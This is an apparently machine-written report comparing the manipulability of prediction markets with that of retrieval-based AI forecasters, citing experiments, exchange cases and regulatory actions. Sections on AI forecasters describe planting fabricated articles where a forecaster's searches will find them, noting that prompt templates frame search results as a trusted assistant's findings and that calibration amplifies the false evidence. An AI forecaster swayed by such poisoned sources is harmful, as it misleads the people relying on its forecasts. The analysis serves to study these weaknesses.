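# Are AI forecasting systems harder to manipulate than prediction markets?

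## What counts as manipulating a forecast

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Because the payment is fixed, people read a contract's price as the probability of the event. An AI forecasting system, or AI forecaster, is a language model with software around it that searches for evidence and returns a probability. Both now cover elections, wars, interest rates and product launches. Trading on the prediction markets supervised by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) passed $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026).

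Anyone who wants to influence what voters, investors or officials believe has a reason to manipulate forecasts. The direct way to manipulate a prediction market is to trade in it. An AI forecaster involves no trading, so a manipulator has to alter what the model reads or the model itself.

### How a market arrives at a probability

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from the investment firm Bridgewater, includes the example of a contract on whether Elon Musk's company xAI would release its model Grok 4 before the end of 2025. A yes share pays $1 if the model is released in time, and a no share pays $1 if it isn't. If yes shares cost 60 cents, a trader who puts the chance of release at 70% expects to make 10 cents on each one. A trader who puts it at 50% expects to make the same on each no share bought at 40 cents. Buying yes shares raises the yes price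 and buying no shares lowers it, so the price settles where the two sides balance.

News moves a market's probability in the same way. On June 27, 2025, Musk announced that Grok 4 would come out just after July 4, and the market's probability jumped to between 95% and 99%. The resolution, the official decision on whether the event had happened, came on July 22. It was yes, so each yes share was worth $1.

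The more liquid a market is, the more money it takes to move the price by a given amount. On the large exchanges, traders post offers to buy and sell, and liquidity depends on how much is on offer near the current price. The arithmetic is easier to follow on Manifold, a smaller platform where software takes the other side of every trade. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) gives the pricing rule. If the software holds *y* yes shares and *n* no shares, the price of yes is *n*/(*n* + *y*), and each trade must leave *y* × *n* unchanged.

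If the software holds 1,000 yes shares and 1,000 no shares, the price is 50%. A buyer pays 105.5 units of currency, which the software turns into 105.5 new shares of each kind. The software then gives the buyer yes shares until the number of yes shares it holds, multiplied by the number of no shares, is back at 1,000,000. The buyer receives 201 yes shares, and the price rises to 55%. If the software had held 10,000 shares of each kind, the same five-point rise would have taken 1,055 units.

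If the true chance is still 50%, the buyer spends 105.5 units on 201 shares that are worth 100.5 on average, for an expected loss of about 5. Those 5 units are the expected profit of whoever buys NO shares until the price is back at 50%. A market's defence against manipulation depends on that profit and on someone noticing it.

Prices can reasonably be read as rough probabilities. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

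### How an AI forecaster arrives at one

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes asking FutureSearch's AI forecaster how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. After two minutes, the system had read 16 websites and started three sub-agents, which are further model runs with their own tasks. Its research included a technical standard for air cleaning and whether homes could adopt it by 2040. After five minutes it answered 7%, with 212 sources, at a cost of $8. Its reasons included the 200-odd viruses that cause colds and the low odds that people would use a nasal spray every day against a mild illness. A rival system, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human expert gave 5–10%.

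Alur and colleagues' AIA Forecaster begins with retrieval, in which the software searches for documents and gives them to the model. The model writes a search query, reads the results and uses them to choose its next query, and it can repeat this any number of times. It needs retrieval to stay current because its own knowledge ends at a training cutoff. For OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the Bridgewater tests, that cutoff was May 31, 2024.

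The documents then become part of the prompt. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI forecasters ("bots"), has published the template that its own bots use. It contains the question, the background, the exact resolution criteria, today's date, and a long summary of news introduced by the words "Your research assistant says". The template therefore presents whatever the search found, true or false, as the work of a trusted colleague. The model must then write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in no, one that ends in yes, and finally a probability.

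Alur and colleagues found single runs unstable because a run may miss a key fact or use the wrong base rate (how often similar events happened in the past). Their system therefore has several agents search and reason independently, then combines their forecasts. The simplest way to do this is to take the average or the median; Metaculus uses the median for its teams of bots. Alur and colleagues first tried having a language model read all the forecasts and settle on one, but it did worse than the plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers. They got better results with a supervisor model that looks for points on which the agents disagree and runs further searches to resolve them.

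The last step is a statistical correction. Language models tend to make forecasts too close to 50%, so an event with a true probability of 85% may get a forecast of 60%. Platt scaling, the correction in the AIA Forecaster, pushes forecasts away from 50%. In its simplest form, it multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant. With a constant of 2, a forecast of 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1) becomes 69% (2.25 to 1). This improves accuracy when the raw forecasts are too close to 50%, but it also enlarges the effect of any false evidence that got through. An article that lifts the raw forecast from 50% to 60% lifts the published one from 50% to 69%.

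### How accurate the two are

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In the 2026 Senate race in Iowa, which Josh Turek won, superforecasters had given Turek 52% and the prediction market Polymarket 43%. ("Superforecaster" is the name for people with a record of beating the crowd in forecasting tournaments.) Their scores on that one question:

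- Superforecasters: (0.52 − 1)² = 0.230
- Polymarket: (0.43 − 1)² = 0.325

The figures come from Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). Over 16 races, the superforecasters' average score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101. These averages count Alaska, which was still undecided, as a win for Mary Peltola. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' work, and 16 races in one election are a small sample.

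The best AI forecasters now perform about as well as the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters at Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Individual bots are still slightly behind the professionals, who took the top four places when everyone competed individually.

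ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters, gives a similar result with a weaker human baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and come from individuals who worked largely alone. The institute concedes the point about the date. The Metaculus result is more reliable because its professionals and bots answered the same questions in the same season. Neither covers every kind of question, though. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as "if this party wins, how likely is a crash?"

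Markets are harder for them to beat. On 1,610 questions from a liquid prediction market, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.126 against 0.111 for the market price, although a blend of the two beat the price alone. In August 2026 Dominus (2026) went through the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found none that had beaten the market price it was given, after allowing for the number of tests. (That many AI forecasters see a market price at all is a complication of its own.)

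A good average score is weak evidence against manipulation, though. Suppose someone pushes one of a thousand forecasts from 50% to 60% and the event does not happen. The average Brier score worsens by only about 0.0001, which nobody would notice, even though that forecast may have been the most important one.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

Manipulating a forecast means deliberately trying to move a published probability away from what the honest evidence supports. A candidate who buys yes shares in his own victory to look like a winner is manipulating the forecast, and so is someone who plants a fake news report where an AI forecaster will find it. The second case counts even if the model reasons correctly from what it read, because the report was fabricated.

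An honest error involves no such intent. In 2021 the exchange Kalshi ran a contract on whether German COVID cases would pass 35,000 in the last week of December. The price was 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, but the contract resolved to yes. The magazine Asterisk (2026) cites this as a miss in a thin market, where contracts in the series drew about $8,000 of trading each. Thin markets are also easier to manipulate, so a bad price alone is not enough to distinguish manipulation from error.

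Unlike manipulation, insider trading usually makes the price more accurate, which often helps people who only read the forecast. If an xAI employee who knew the release date had bought yes shares in the Grok 4 market before Musk's announcement, the employee would have taken money unfairly from other traders but moved the price closer to the truth. The law also treats insider trading as a separate wrong. A commentary on Mondaq describes two cases in which a platform accused traders of misappropriating nonpublic information, a charge about where the information came from rather than about distorting the price.

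Traders can also tamper with the event itself. In September 2026 the CFTC warned exchanges about contracts on whether a person will say certain words or attend an event, as reported in Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*. A speaker who holds yes shares can say the word. The CFTC treats this as manipulation, which makes sense for a regulator, but the forecast may still be perfectly accurate because the speaker changed the event it was about. Traders can also interfere with how a question is resolved. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander mentions bettors who threatened journalists over coverage that would cost them money, and the far more common practice of exploiting wording that does not match what the question plainly means. He offers both as reasons to prefer an AI forecaster, which has no money on the answer.

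Intent is the difficult part of the definition because outsiders can rarely observe it. A candidate who buys shares in his own victory may sincerely think he will win. Rasooly and Rozzi avoided this problem in their experiment by choosing at random which way to trade. A random trade carries no information about the event, so any lasting effect on the price is distortion, whatever the trader intended.

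### Who would want to, and who would be misled

Some manipulators want profit. In a prediction market, a trader can push a price up, wait for others to follow and sell to them. If an AI forecaster's owner bets on its output, a manipulator can profit by misleading the system and taking the other side of its bets. Some owners do bet this way. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months.

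Others want to gain publicity or sway a decision. Rasooly and Rozzi note that politicians have often bet on themselves, hoping to raise the market's estimate of their chances. Before the US government cancelled its planned Policy Analysis Market in 2003, critics worried that terrorists would trade to draw attention away from their real targets, although the design did not allow bets on the place or time of an attack. Unlike profit-seekers, people with these motives do not need to make money, which matters for defence. They would accept the expected loss of 5 units in the Manifold example as an advertising expense.

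Market prices already have a wide audience. The CFTC lists news media, sports leagues, financial institutions and ordinary Americans among those who use them as information. Asterisk names energy traders and shipping companies as the clearest beneficiaries of market forecasts during the 2026 Iran war. It adds that mainstream media increasingly cite Polymarket, so many readers see a price without seeing how much money was traded, which is often little. The median market on risks such as military strikes or bank failures had $82,000 of trading, and the median market that helps interpret economic news had $13,000 by the end of 2025.

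The people who use AI forecasts are less visible. Traders and investment firms use specialised systems, but many more people ask a chatbot whether a tariff will survive in court or what could go wrong with a business plan, and get a forecast without explicitly asking for one. Writing in Asterisk, the head of FutureSearch, who has an interest in the matter, thinks most people would prefer the chatbot's answer to a market's even where it is less accurate. An AI forecast also costs eight dollars and takes five minutes, while a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks, so AI forecasts will probably spread to decisions for which nobody would have commissioned a forecast before.

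### Five yardsticks

"Harder to manipulate" can mean several things, and a system that is harder to manipulate in one sense may be easier in another. Buying shares in a prediction market may move the price immediately, but the effect may be gone by evening. Planting a false article to mislead an AI system may fail on most attempts, but when it works, the article may keep misleading every new run that finds it. This report uses five measures to distinguish these effects.

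| Yardstick | Prediction market | AI forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| What an attempt costs | The expected loss on the trades, plus the money tied up until resolution | The cost of writing and placing false material, or of influencing the model's training |
| How often it works | The share of attempts that leave the price displaced after a stated time | The share of attempts in which the material reaches the model and changes its answer, beyond the changes that repeated runs show anyway |
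| How long it lasts | Until other trades bring the price back | Until searches stop returning the material, or the operator replaces the model |
| Whether anyone notices | Trading records, and gaps between one exchange's price and another's | Source lists, and gaps between repeated runs or between different systems |
| Who gains by correcting it | Any trader who takes the other side | The operator, through its reputation; no payment goes to an outsider who finds the error |

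## How far trades can move a market price

Economists who defend prediction markets argue that manipulation attracts traders who correct the price, because they can expect to profit from the manipulator's losses. In large, widely watched markets, other traders have reversed manipulators' price changes within minutes or hours. But in one large experiment on small markets, more than half of the effect on prices remained two months later.

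### Why a wrong price should correct itself

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) puts the argument into mathematical form by adapting a model of trading that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In Kyle's model, an informed trader knows what an asset is worth, while "noise traders" buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value. A market maker takes the other side of all their trades. The market maker sees only the total that the others want to buy or sell, and raises the price when they are buying on balance because the informed trader may be among the buyers.

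Noise trading makes the informed trader's orders harder to detect. If noise trading doubles, the market maker reacts half as strongly to each share bought, so the informed trader can trade twice as much and make twice the profit. The price stays as accurate as before because the extra informed trading offsets the extra noise.

Hanson and Oprea modeled a market with a manipulator who wants the price to be close to some target. The other traders are unsure what the target is, but they know its average and allow for it, so the average has no effect on the price. If everyone expects a candidate's friends to buy 1,000 shares, traders learn nothing from a purchase of 1,000 shares. The unpredictable part of the manipulator's trading acts like noise, which raises the profit from being informed. This gives people more reason to do research, which can make the price more accurate.

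Hanson concludes in *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that a real-money market open to almost anyone should become more accurate when wealthy interests are known to want to manipulate it. The law professors Macey and Enriques (2026) take a similar view in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*. They argue that manipulators pay for correcting the prices they distort, unless they can fool others for long enough to sell. Macey and Enriques therefore see little case for a blanket ban on manipulation by ordinary buying and selling.

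Traders can correct a manipulated price only if at least one of them knows it is wrong or can find out at a reasonable cost. That person also needs enough money to bet against the manipulator and must be willing to leave it in the market until the question resolves. Other traders must also not mistake the manipulator for someone with inside knowledge.

Rasooly and Rozzi built a model in which nobody knows the truth. In their basic simulation, 11 traders with 100 units of currency each have probability estimates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. An outsider then buys yes shares until the price rises from 50% to 55%. Optimists now hold fewer yes shares because the shares cost more, pessimists buy more no shares, and anyone whose estimate lies between 50% and 55% switches from yes to no. These trades lower the price, but it falls only about 40% of the way back to 50% because the traders dislike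 risk and have limited money. With more traders, it falls back further and faster. If the traders adopt the market price as their belief, it does not fall back at all.

Traders on real exchanges seem to look for information in each other's orders. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million trades on Kalshi and found that informed trading moved prices more in single-name markets than in broad-based ones. A manipulator could exploit this, because a large uninformed order can look just like an insider's.

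### What it costs to push a price and hold it there

Under Manifold's pricing rule, a single trade can move the price cheaply. Suppose the software holds 100 yes shares and 100 no shares, a tenth of the number in the earlier example, so the price is again 50%. The table shows how many units of currency a manipulator would pay to raise the price.

| New price | Stake | Yes shares received | Expected loss if the true chance is 50% |
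|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10.55 | 20.10 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 22.47 | 40.82 | 2.06 |
| 70% | 52.75 | 87.29 | 9.11 |

The expected loss grows quickly with the size of the push. A ten-point push costs about four times as much as a five-point one.

A trader who wants to move the price from 55% back to 50% pays 9.55 units for 20.10 no shares, which are worth 10.05 on average. The expected profit is the 0.50 that the manipulator lost, a return of about 5%. The shares pay out only at resolution, and the trader has an even chance of losing the whole stake. If the event is a year away, a savings account might be a better investment.

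The reward shrinks further as the price gets closer to the truth. Correcting a two-point error takes 3.92 units and earns 0.08, a return of 2%. So we should expect traders to correct large errors quickly and small ones slowly, if at all.

Holding the price at 55% costs much more than moving it there once, because the manipulator has to spend another 10.55 units each time other traders bring it back to 50%. Doing so once an hour for 30 days would tie up about 7,600 units, with an expected loss of about 360.

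The same reasoning applies to an exchange where traders post offers. Suppose they offer 500 yes shares at each of 51, 52, 53 and 54 cents. A manipulator can buy all 2,000 for $1,050, and the next buyer will have to pay at least 55 cents. If the true chance is 50%, the manipulator's expected loss is $50. To keep the price up, the manipulator must then buy every new share offered below 55 cents.

### Large markets recovered quickly

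The economist Colin Camerer ran an early field test at racetracks, which pool bets and share them among the winners, so a large bet on a horse shortens its odds. For *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998), he placed bets of $500 and $1,000, then cancelled them, and compared each horse with a similar one he had not bet on. The bets visibly moved the odds and drew in slightly more money from others, but the net effect was close to zero. Camerer's explanation is that some bettors thought the bets contained information and others did not, so their reactions roughly cancelled out. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, he withdrew the bets after about 12 minutes and the effect disappeared within about 20.

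We can learn only a little about prediction markets from racetrack evidence. A racetrack bettor with inside information has good reason to wait until the last moment, because others who copy the bet reduce its payout. An early bet is therefore weak evidence of inside knowledge. In a prediction market, traders lock in their price when they buy, so an early purchase is stronger evidence.

*Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) studied election markets. On October 15, 2004, the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election fell from 54 to 10 within three minutes on TradeSports, an online exchange. The exchange confirmed that a single investor was responsible. Three minutes after the selling stopped, the effect on the price was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An earlier attack, on September 13, lowered the price by 13 points, and the effect lasted about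 45 minutes after the selling ended.

The October trader would have lost more than 10% by buying the shares back immediately. But the attack cost only about $20,000 and received wide press coverage, including in the Wall Street Journal, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. Rhode and Strumpf point out that it may have succeeded if the aim was publicity.

On October 23, 2012, a large order on another exchange, Intrade, similarly raised Mitt Romney's price from just under 41 cents to almost 49, which made the presidential race look nearly tied. According to Free Systems' *When Predictions Become News*, the price soon fell back and the media barely noticed.

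Rhode and Strumpf also collected betting odds from New York newspapers between 1880 and 1944. In 1916, people bet about $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party officials bet openly, and their opponents often accused them of trying to distort the odds. Rhode and Strumpf found 19 accusations of outright manipulation. When the alleged manipulators favoured a Republican candidate for president, the Democrat's price fell by 2 points and recovered the next day. When they favoured the Democrat, the Democrat's price rose by about 12 points over two days and then fell back sharply. When state and city races were included, Democratic prices were still slightly raised after five days.

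Some of these accusations may have been false. People are also more likely to allege manipulation when the odds move unusually, so the sample probably leaves out successful manipulation that nobody noticed.

An experiment in the same paper avoids this problem. In 2000, one author made 11 planned trades in the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university-run exchange with small stakes. The previous day's Dow Jones index determined which party each trade backed, so the trades contained no information about the election. They totalled $3,116, about 2% of all trading in the presidential markets. The author traded late in the evening, when few people were watching and a price change would be harder to dismiss.

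Prices rose by an average of 4% of their value in the first half hour. Half of the rise was gone within two hours, and all of it within twelve. Iowa ran two markets on the same election, one on who would win the most votes and one on vote shares. A purchase in one market hardly moved the price in the other, which suggests that traders didn't take it for real news. When the experimenter traded in both markets at once, as a real insider might, the effect lasted about a day. A manipulator who imitates an insider more convincingly may therefore move prices for longer.

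Eleven trades are enough to show that most of the effect disappeared quickly, but too few to rule out a small lasting effect. These were also prominent elections, with thousands of people following the news. Most questions people now trade on are much more obscure.

### Manipulators who do not mind losing

In a laboratory, researchers can control what traders know and then compare the price with the asset's true value. Hanson, Oprea and David Porter ran such an experiment in 2006, which *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes. An asset would pay one of three amounts. Half of the traders were told that one of the amounts was wrong, and the rest were told that another was wrong, so together they could work out the correct one. Some traders also earned a bonus for a higher median price. The others knew that these traders would try to raise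 the price and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed, much as Hanson and Oprea's theory would predict.

*Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, describes a second experiment, which tested whether manipulators could fool people who only watched the market. Some traders were paid a bonus that depended on how many observers predicted a chosen outcome. These traders tried to move prices, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate.

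In both experiments, however, the manipulators bore their own trading losses. Deck and colleagues removed this restraint by paying a manipulator only for misleading forecasters, who watched the market and bet on the outcome. The manipulator knew the true answer and had 1,200 units of money, a third of the total. Eight ordinary traders each had 300 units and a private hint that was right two times out of three.

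Without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all eight hints was 0.69, or 0.59 when the ordinary traders had more cash. With manipulators, it fell to 0.02, so the price was useless as a forecast. Unfilled offers remained informative, which suggests that someone who sees only the latest price is easier to fool than someone who sees all the offers.

The researchers deliberately favoured the manipulator and ran only one session of 20 short rounds for each version of the experiment, so the result shows that self-correction can fail, but not how often. Still, the setup is fairly realistic for a political donor who cares much more about an election than a few thousand dollars.

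### Small markets stayed distorted

Rasooly and Rozzi ran the largest experiment, on 817 Manifold markets between December 2023 and April 2024. They randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. They bought YES shares in the first group until the price rose by 5 points, bought NO shares in the second until it fell by 5 points, and left the third alone. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

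The first two groups therefore started 10 points apart. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days, and 5.6 after 60 days. The 60-day gap is clearly above zero, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points. Traders corrected a quarter of the original distortion in the first week and only another 6% over the next three weeks. We should expect this slowdown if small errors are hardly worth correcting.

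The table shows which kinds of market resisted better, giving the gap after one week. Every row except the first compares markets above and below the median.

| Feature of the market | Gap where present or high | Gap where absent or low | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 points | 7.7 points | 0.096 |
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 | 8.1 | 0.041 |
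| Number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 | 0.056 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 | 8.4 | 0.071 |
| Total trading to date | 6.9 | 8.1 | 0.191 |

Recent trading made the clearest difference to how far a trade moved the price. A market with a large total volume can still be easy to move if traders have stopped paying attention to it.

In the roughly 76 markets with a matching Metaculus question, traders reversed 47% of the distortion in a week, compared with 23% in the other markets. This suggests that an outside probability estimate protects a market, probably because traders who can look up a second estimate have less need to treat the market price as evidence. However, with so few matching markets, the difference could be due to chance. Questions that appear on both platforms may also attract better-informed traders. The result agrees with the theory, but I would not rely on it heavily without a repeat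 of the experiment.

The study's main limitation is that its markets were small. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market where moving the price by 5 points would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's play money. Users could convert this money into charitable donations at 100 units to the dollar, so no push cost more than $2. The average market had 27 traders and a total of about $19 in trading. Near a price of 50%, correcting even the most expensive push would have earned about 10 cents for charity, which probably helps explain why many people didn't do it.

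The experiment was repeated when Manifold introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars. Trades moved 110 of these markets by 4 points each, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap between the two groups shrank from its initial 8 points but persisted on each of the six days with complete data. Real money alone did not make the markets noticeably more resistant. Among markets with some trading in the previous 24 hours, traders reversed 43% of the distortion, compared with 51% in similar play-money markets.

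Rasooly and Rozzi think their results understate the danger, because they traded only once in each market and a real manipulator could trade repeatedly. They also suspect that a push of a given size would last longer in a very large market, since it would cost more to undo and look more like an informed trade. The quick recoveries on TradeSports and Intrade are evidence against that suspicion. But very large purchases may be less believable than moderate ones, so those attacks may have been easier to correct than a gradual push of a few points.

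### Suspected attempts since 2024

The more people trust prediction markets, the more there is to gain by manipulating them, which Rothschild and Sethi (2015) call a paradox. They point out that a wealthy partisan might move a candidate's price to keep campaign contributions coming in. Prices also lean towards the beliefs of the traders with the most money, who may not be the best informed.

Before the 2024 presidential election, the Wall Street Journal reported on a "mystery" $30 million wave of bets on Donald Trump that had moved a popular prediction market. Trump won, so anyone who held those bets until the end made money. We can't tell from this whether the bets were sincere, because a manipulator who happened to back the winner would have made money too.

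In another case from 2024, traders had a clearer motive to move the price. Polymarket had a side market that settled on September 6 according to the price in its main presidential market. Protos' *Did a Polymarket trader rig election odds for a side bet?* reported users' claims that wealthy traders were placing large orders in the main market to win $4 million in the side market. Their evidence was screenshots of strange price movements, which do not prove the claim. But such a scheme could work even in a market that corrects itself, because the price has to be wrong only when the side market settles.

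Kalshi says that a trader bet more than $1 million on Spencer Pratt, a Republican in the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral primary, and moved the odds for only nine seconds, according to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026). The figure comes from Kalshi's own study, and the company has an obvious interest in the result. Even if the figure is correct, one quick recovery does not show that the price was right. In the days before the primary, Pratt was the favourite for second place on both Kalshi and Polymarket but third in the largest polls, according to Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket crack down on paid influencers claiming election fraud* (2026). Commentators on social media cited the odds as evidence that he could reach the runoff.

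Most political markets attract far less money than that one. *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), by the research group Anti-Corruption Data Collective (ACDC), examines 7,466 markets on the 2026 congressional races. On Kalshi, 95% of the money was in 50 of the 470 races. ACDC's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* reports that 80% of markets on Polymarket had fewer than 100 participating wallets, and that ten wallets accounted for 17% of all the money bet there. One person can own several wallets, so the number of people may be even smaller.

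ACDC considers 87% of the markets susceptible to manipulation because they had either less than $10,000 in bets or very few traders. (Its summary page gives the same 87% for markets under $10,000 alone, so the exact figure is uncertain.) The cost of moving a price depends on the offers available at the time, so the volume of past bets is only a rough guide to it. But in a market with $10,000 in bets, someone with $5,000 would have roughly the same financial weight as the manipulator in Deck and colleagues' experiment, and $5,000 is a small expense for a congressional campaign.

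### Catching and punishing manipulators

Exchanges record every trade, and sudden attacks are easy to see. Trading was about a hundred times heavier than usual during the two TradeSports attacks. Fast buying can also be a clue, because a trader who wants a low price usually buys slowly to avoid pushing it up, while a manipulator wants to push it up. But a patient manipulator can avoid both signs, and none of the 5-point pushes on Manifold would have looked unusual.

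Trading records are also of little use for determining motives. Macey and Enriques discuss a screen that the researchers Mitts and Ofir developed to detect insider trading, which flagged 197,705 suspicious positions in markets that had since resolved. The flagged traders had backed the winning side 75.0% of the time, compared with the 74.4% implied by the prices they paid. The highest-scoring group did much better than its prices implied, but most of the flagged positions showed no sign of special knowledge. A screen for manipulation would face a similar problem, because many honest traders also place large or badly timed bets.

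In the United States, the Commodity Exchange Act and the CFTC's antifraud rules prohibit manipulation. But no statute defines it, and according to Macey and Enriques, courts have struggled for decades to distinguish it from aggressive but legitimate trading. A case is easier to prove when the trader has also lied. In July 2026 the CFTC penalised George Santos, a former congressman, over a Kalshi contract on whether he would attend that year's State of the Union address. It found that he had traded the contract while posting misleading statements about his plans to attend, in order to move the price in his favour. Santos had to give up $17,569.98, pay a $17,500 penalty and stop trading for three years.

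Exchanges can also punish people for breaking exchange rules, without having to prove that anyone meant to distort a price. In April 2026 Kalshi penalised three candidates for betting on their own races (ForkLog, *Kalshi penalises three US politicians for betting on their own races*, 2026). Matt Klein, who said he had bet about $50 out of curiosity, had to pay $540, and a candidate named Enriquez had to pay $784. Mark Moran, a Senate candidate who refused to cooperate with the investigation, had to pay $6,229 and return his profits.

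These penalties are many times larger than the bets, which should discourage people who trade for profit but may not discourage someone who wants publicity. Moran said he bet about $100 because he wanted to get caught. He said he was inspired by what he believed was manipulation of Polymarket's odds on the 2025 New York mayoral race. He told reporters the attention was worth the $100, according to TechSpot's *Kalshi fines candidates for betting on their own elections* (2026).

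## What manipulation ends when nobody trades

Nobody can move an AI forecaster's answer by trading, and the system pays nobody when an event happens. The lack of a payout may matter more, because the chance of one has led people on prediction markets to interfere with events, the journalists who report on them, and the records that settle bets.

### The argument for AI forecasters

In 2024 the makers of FiveThirtyNine, an AI forecaster built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, wrote that it lacked many of the drawbacks of prediction markets. It answered within seconds, and nobody had to offer cash prizes. The makers didn't mention manipulation. Scott Alexander came closer to the subject in July 2026, when he wrote in Astral Codex Ten that, unlike prediction markets, "AIs aren't after your money".

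Neither claims outright that AI forecasters are harder to manipulate, but an argument for that view can be assembled from their remarks:

1. An AI forecaster has no price, so a manipulator can't move the forecast by trading.
2. It pays nothing when the event happens, so nobody gains by tampering with the event or with the official record of it.
3. Nobody is betting against the user, so nobody gains by reading the question against its plain meaning.
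4. Anyone who doubts an answer can ask again for a few dollars.

The claim that nobody can manipulate an AI forecast by trading is true, except for systems that read market prices. It rules out the cheapest attack on small markets, where Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by five points for $2 or less. The other three claims are only partly true.

### Moving the price that settles a bet

The best evidence that payouts cause tampering comes from Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract. An "up" share pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute window at or above its starting price. Until August 2026, Polymarket took the starting and ending prices from single readings by Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. Someone who held "up" shares could therefore buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to try to raise its price to at least the starting price.

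Suppose a trader holds 10,000 "up" shares, and Bitcoin is slightly below its starting price with ten seconds left. The trader buys $500,000 of Bitcoin, which lifts the price just enough for the shares to win. Selling the Bitcoin a minute later loses 0.05%, or $250, but the shares pay $10,000 instead of nothing.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found signs of this on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. After Polymarket launched the contract in February 2026, net order flow on Binance in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. The rise was 3.9 times as large in windows where the two sides were nearly even, when a push is most likely to change the result. In those windows, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas the effect of real news would have lasted.

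The researchers then looked at the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600 in all. A side with a 90–100% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time in normal windows, but 34% of the time when heavy late trading went against it. The researchers identified 821 wallets as likely manipulators and estimated that they made $8.2 million in these windows, while retail traders lost $7.6 million.

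The wallets were chosen for their profits, so some of the owners may have just been lucky. The evidence from a later rule change is more convincing. In August 2026 Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, soon taken over the final 60 seconds, so a ten-second push had only a sixth of its former effect. A similar group of 921 wallets made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after. The end of a lucky streak could explain that drop, but not why the unusual trading on Binance largely disappeared too, or why the remaining pushes no longer changed results.

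So an exchange can prevent much of this tampering without giving up trading. A longer window also helps. Dai and colleagues found that late order flow rose by only 7% for the fifteen-minute contract, and they detected no effect on the price.

Even if an AI forecaster pays nobody, manipulation can still make its forecasts wrong when people bet on the same event elsewhere. In this case, the manipulators changed the price of Bitcoin itself, so an AI forecaster that gave the favoured side a 95% chance would have been wrong just as often as the market.

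### Tampering with records and witnesses

Many contracts depend on a single instrument, map or news report. On the early evening of April 6, 2026, the reading from the temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris jumped to 22°C, after averaging 18°C that afternoon. A Polymarket user won $14,000 by betting on 22°C, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Nine days later the reading reached 22°C again, and another user won $20,000. Betting volume on each day was more than double the usual level, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). The French weather service inspected the station and filed a complaint for tampering, but this does not prove that a bettor was responsible.

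In November 2025 Polymarket users were betting on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month. Polymarket settles such bets using a map published by the Institute for the Study of War, a research organisation in Washington. 404 Media reported that someone edited the map to show a Russian advance that had not happened, and that the advance disappeared from it after the bet resolved. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that some bettors stood to profit by up to 33,000% and that the institute removed an employee. In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), the institute called the edit unauthorised and apologised, but did not mention betting.

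A false record may need to last only a few minutes. The website Struct lists the rules of a similar Polymarket contract with a deadline of November 30. Under those rules, once Russia had captured the whole town, any later loss of control would not count.

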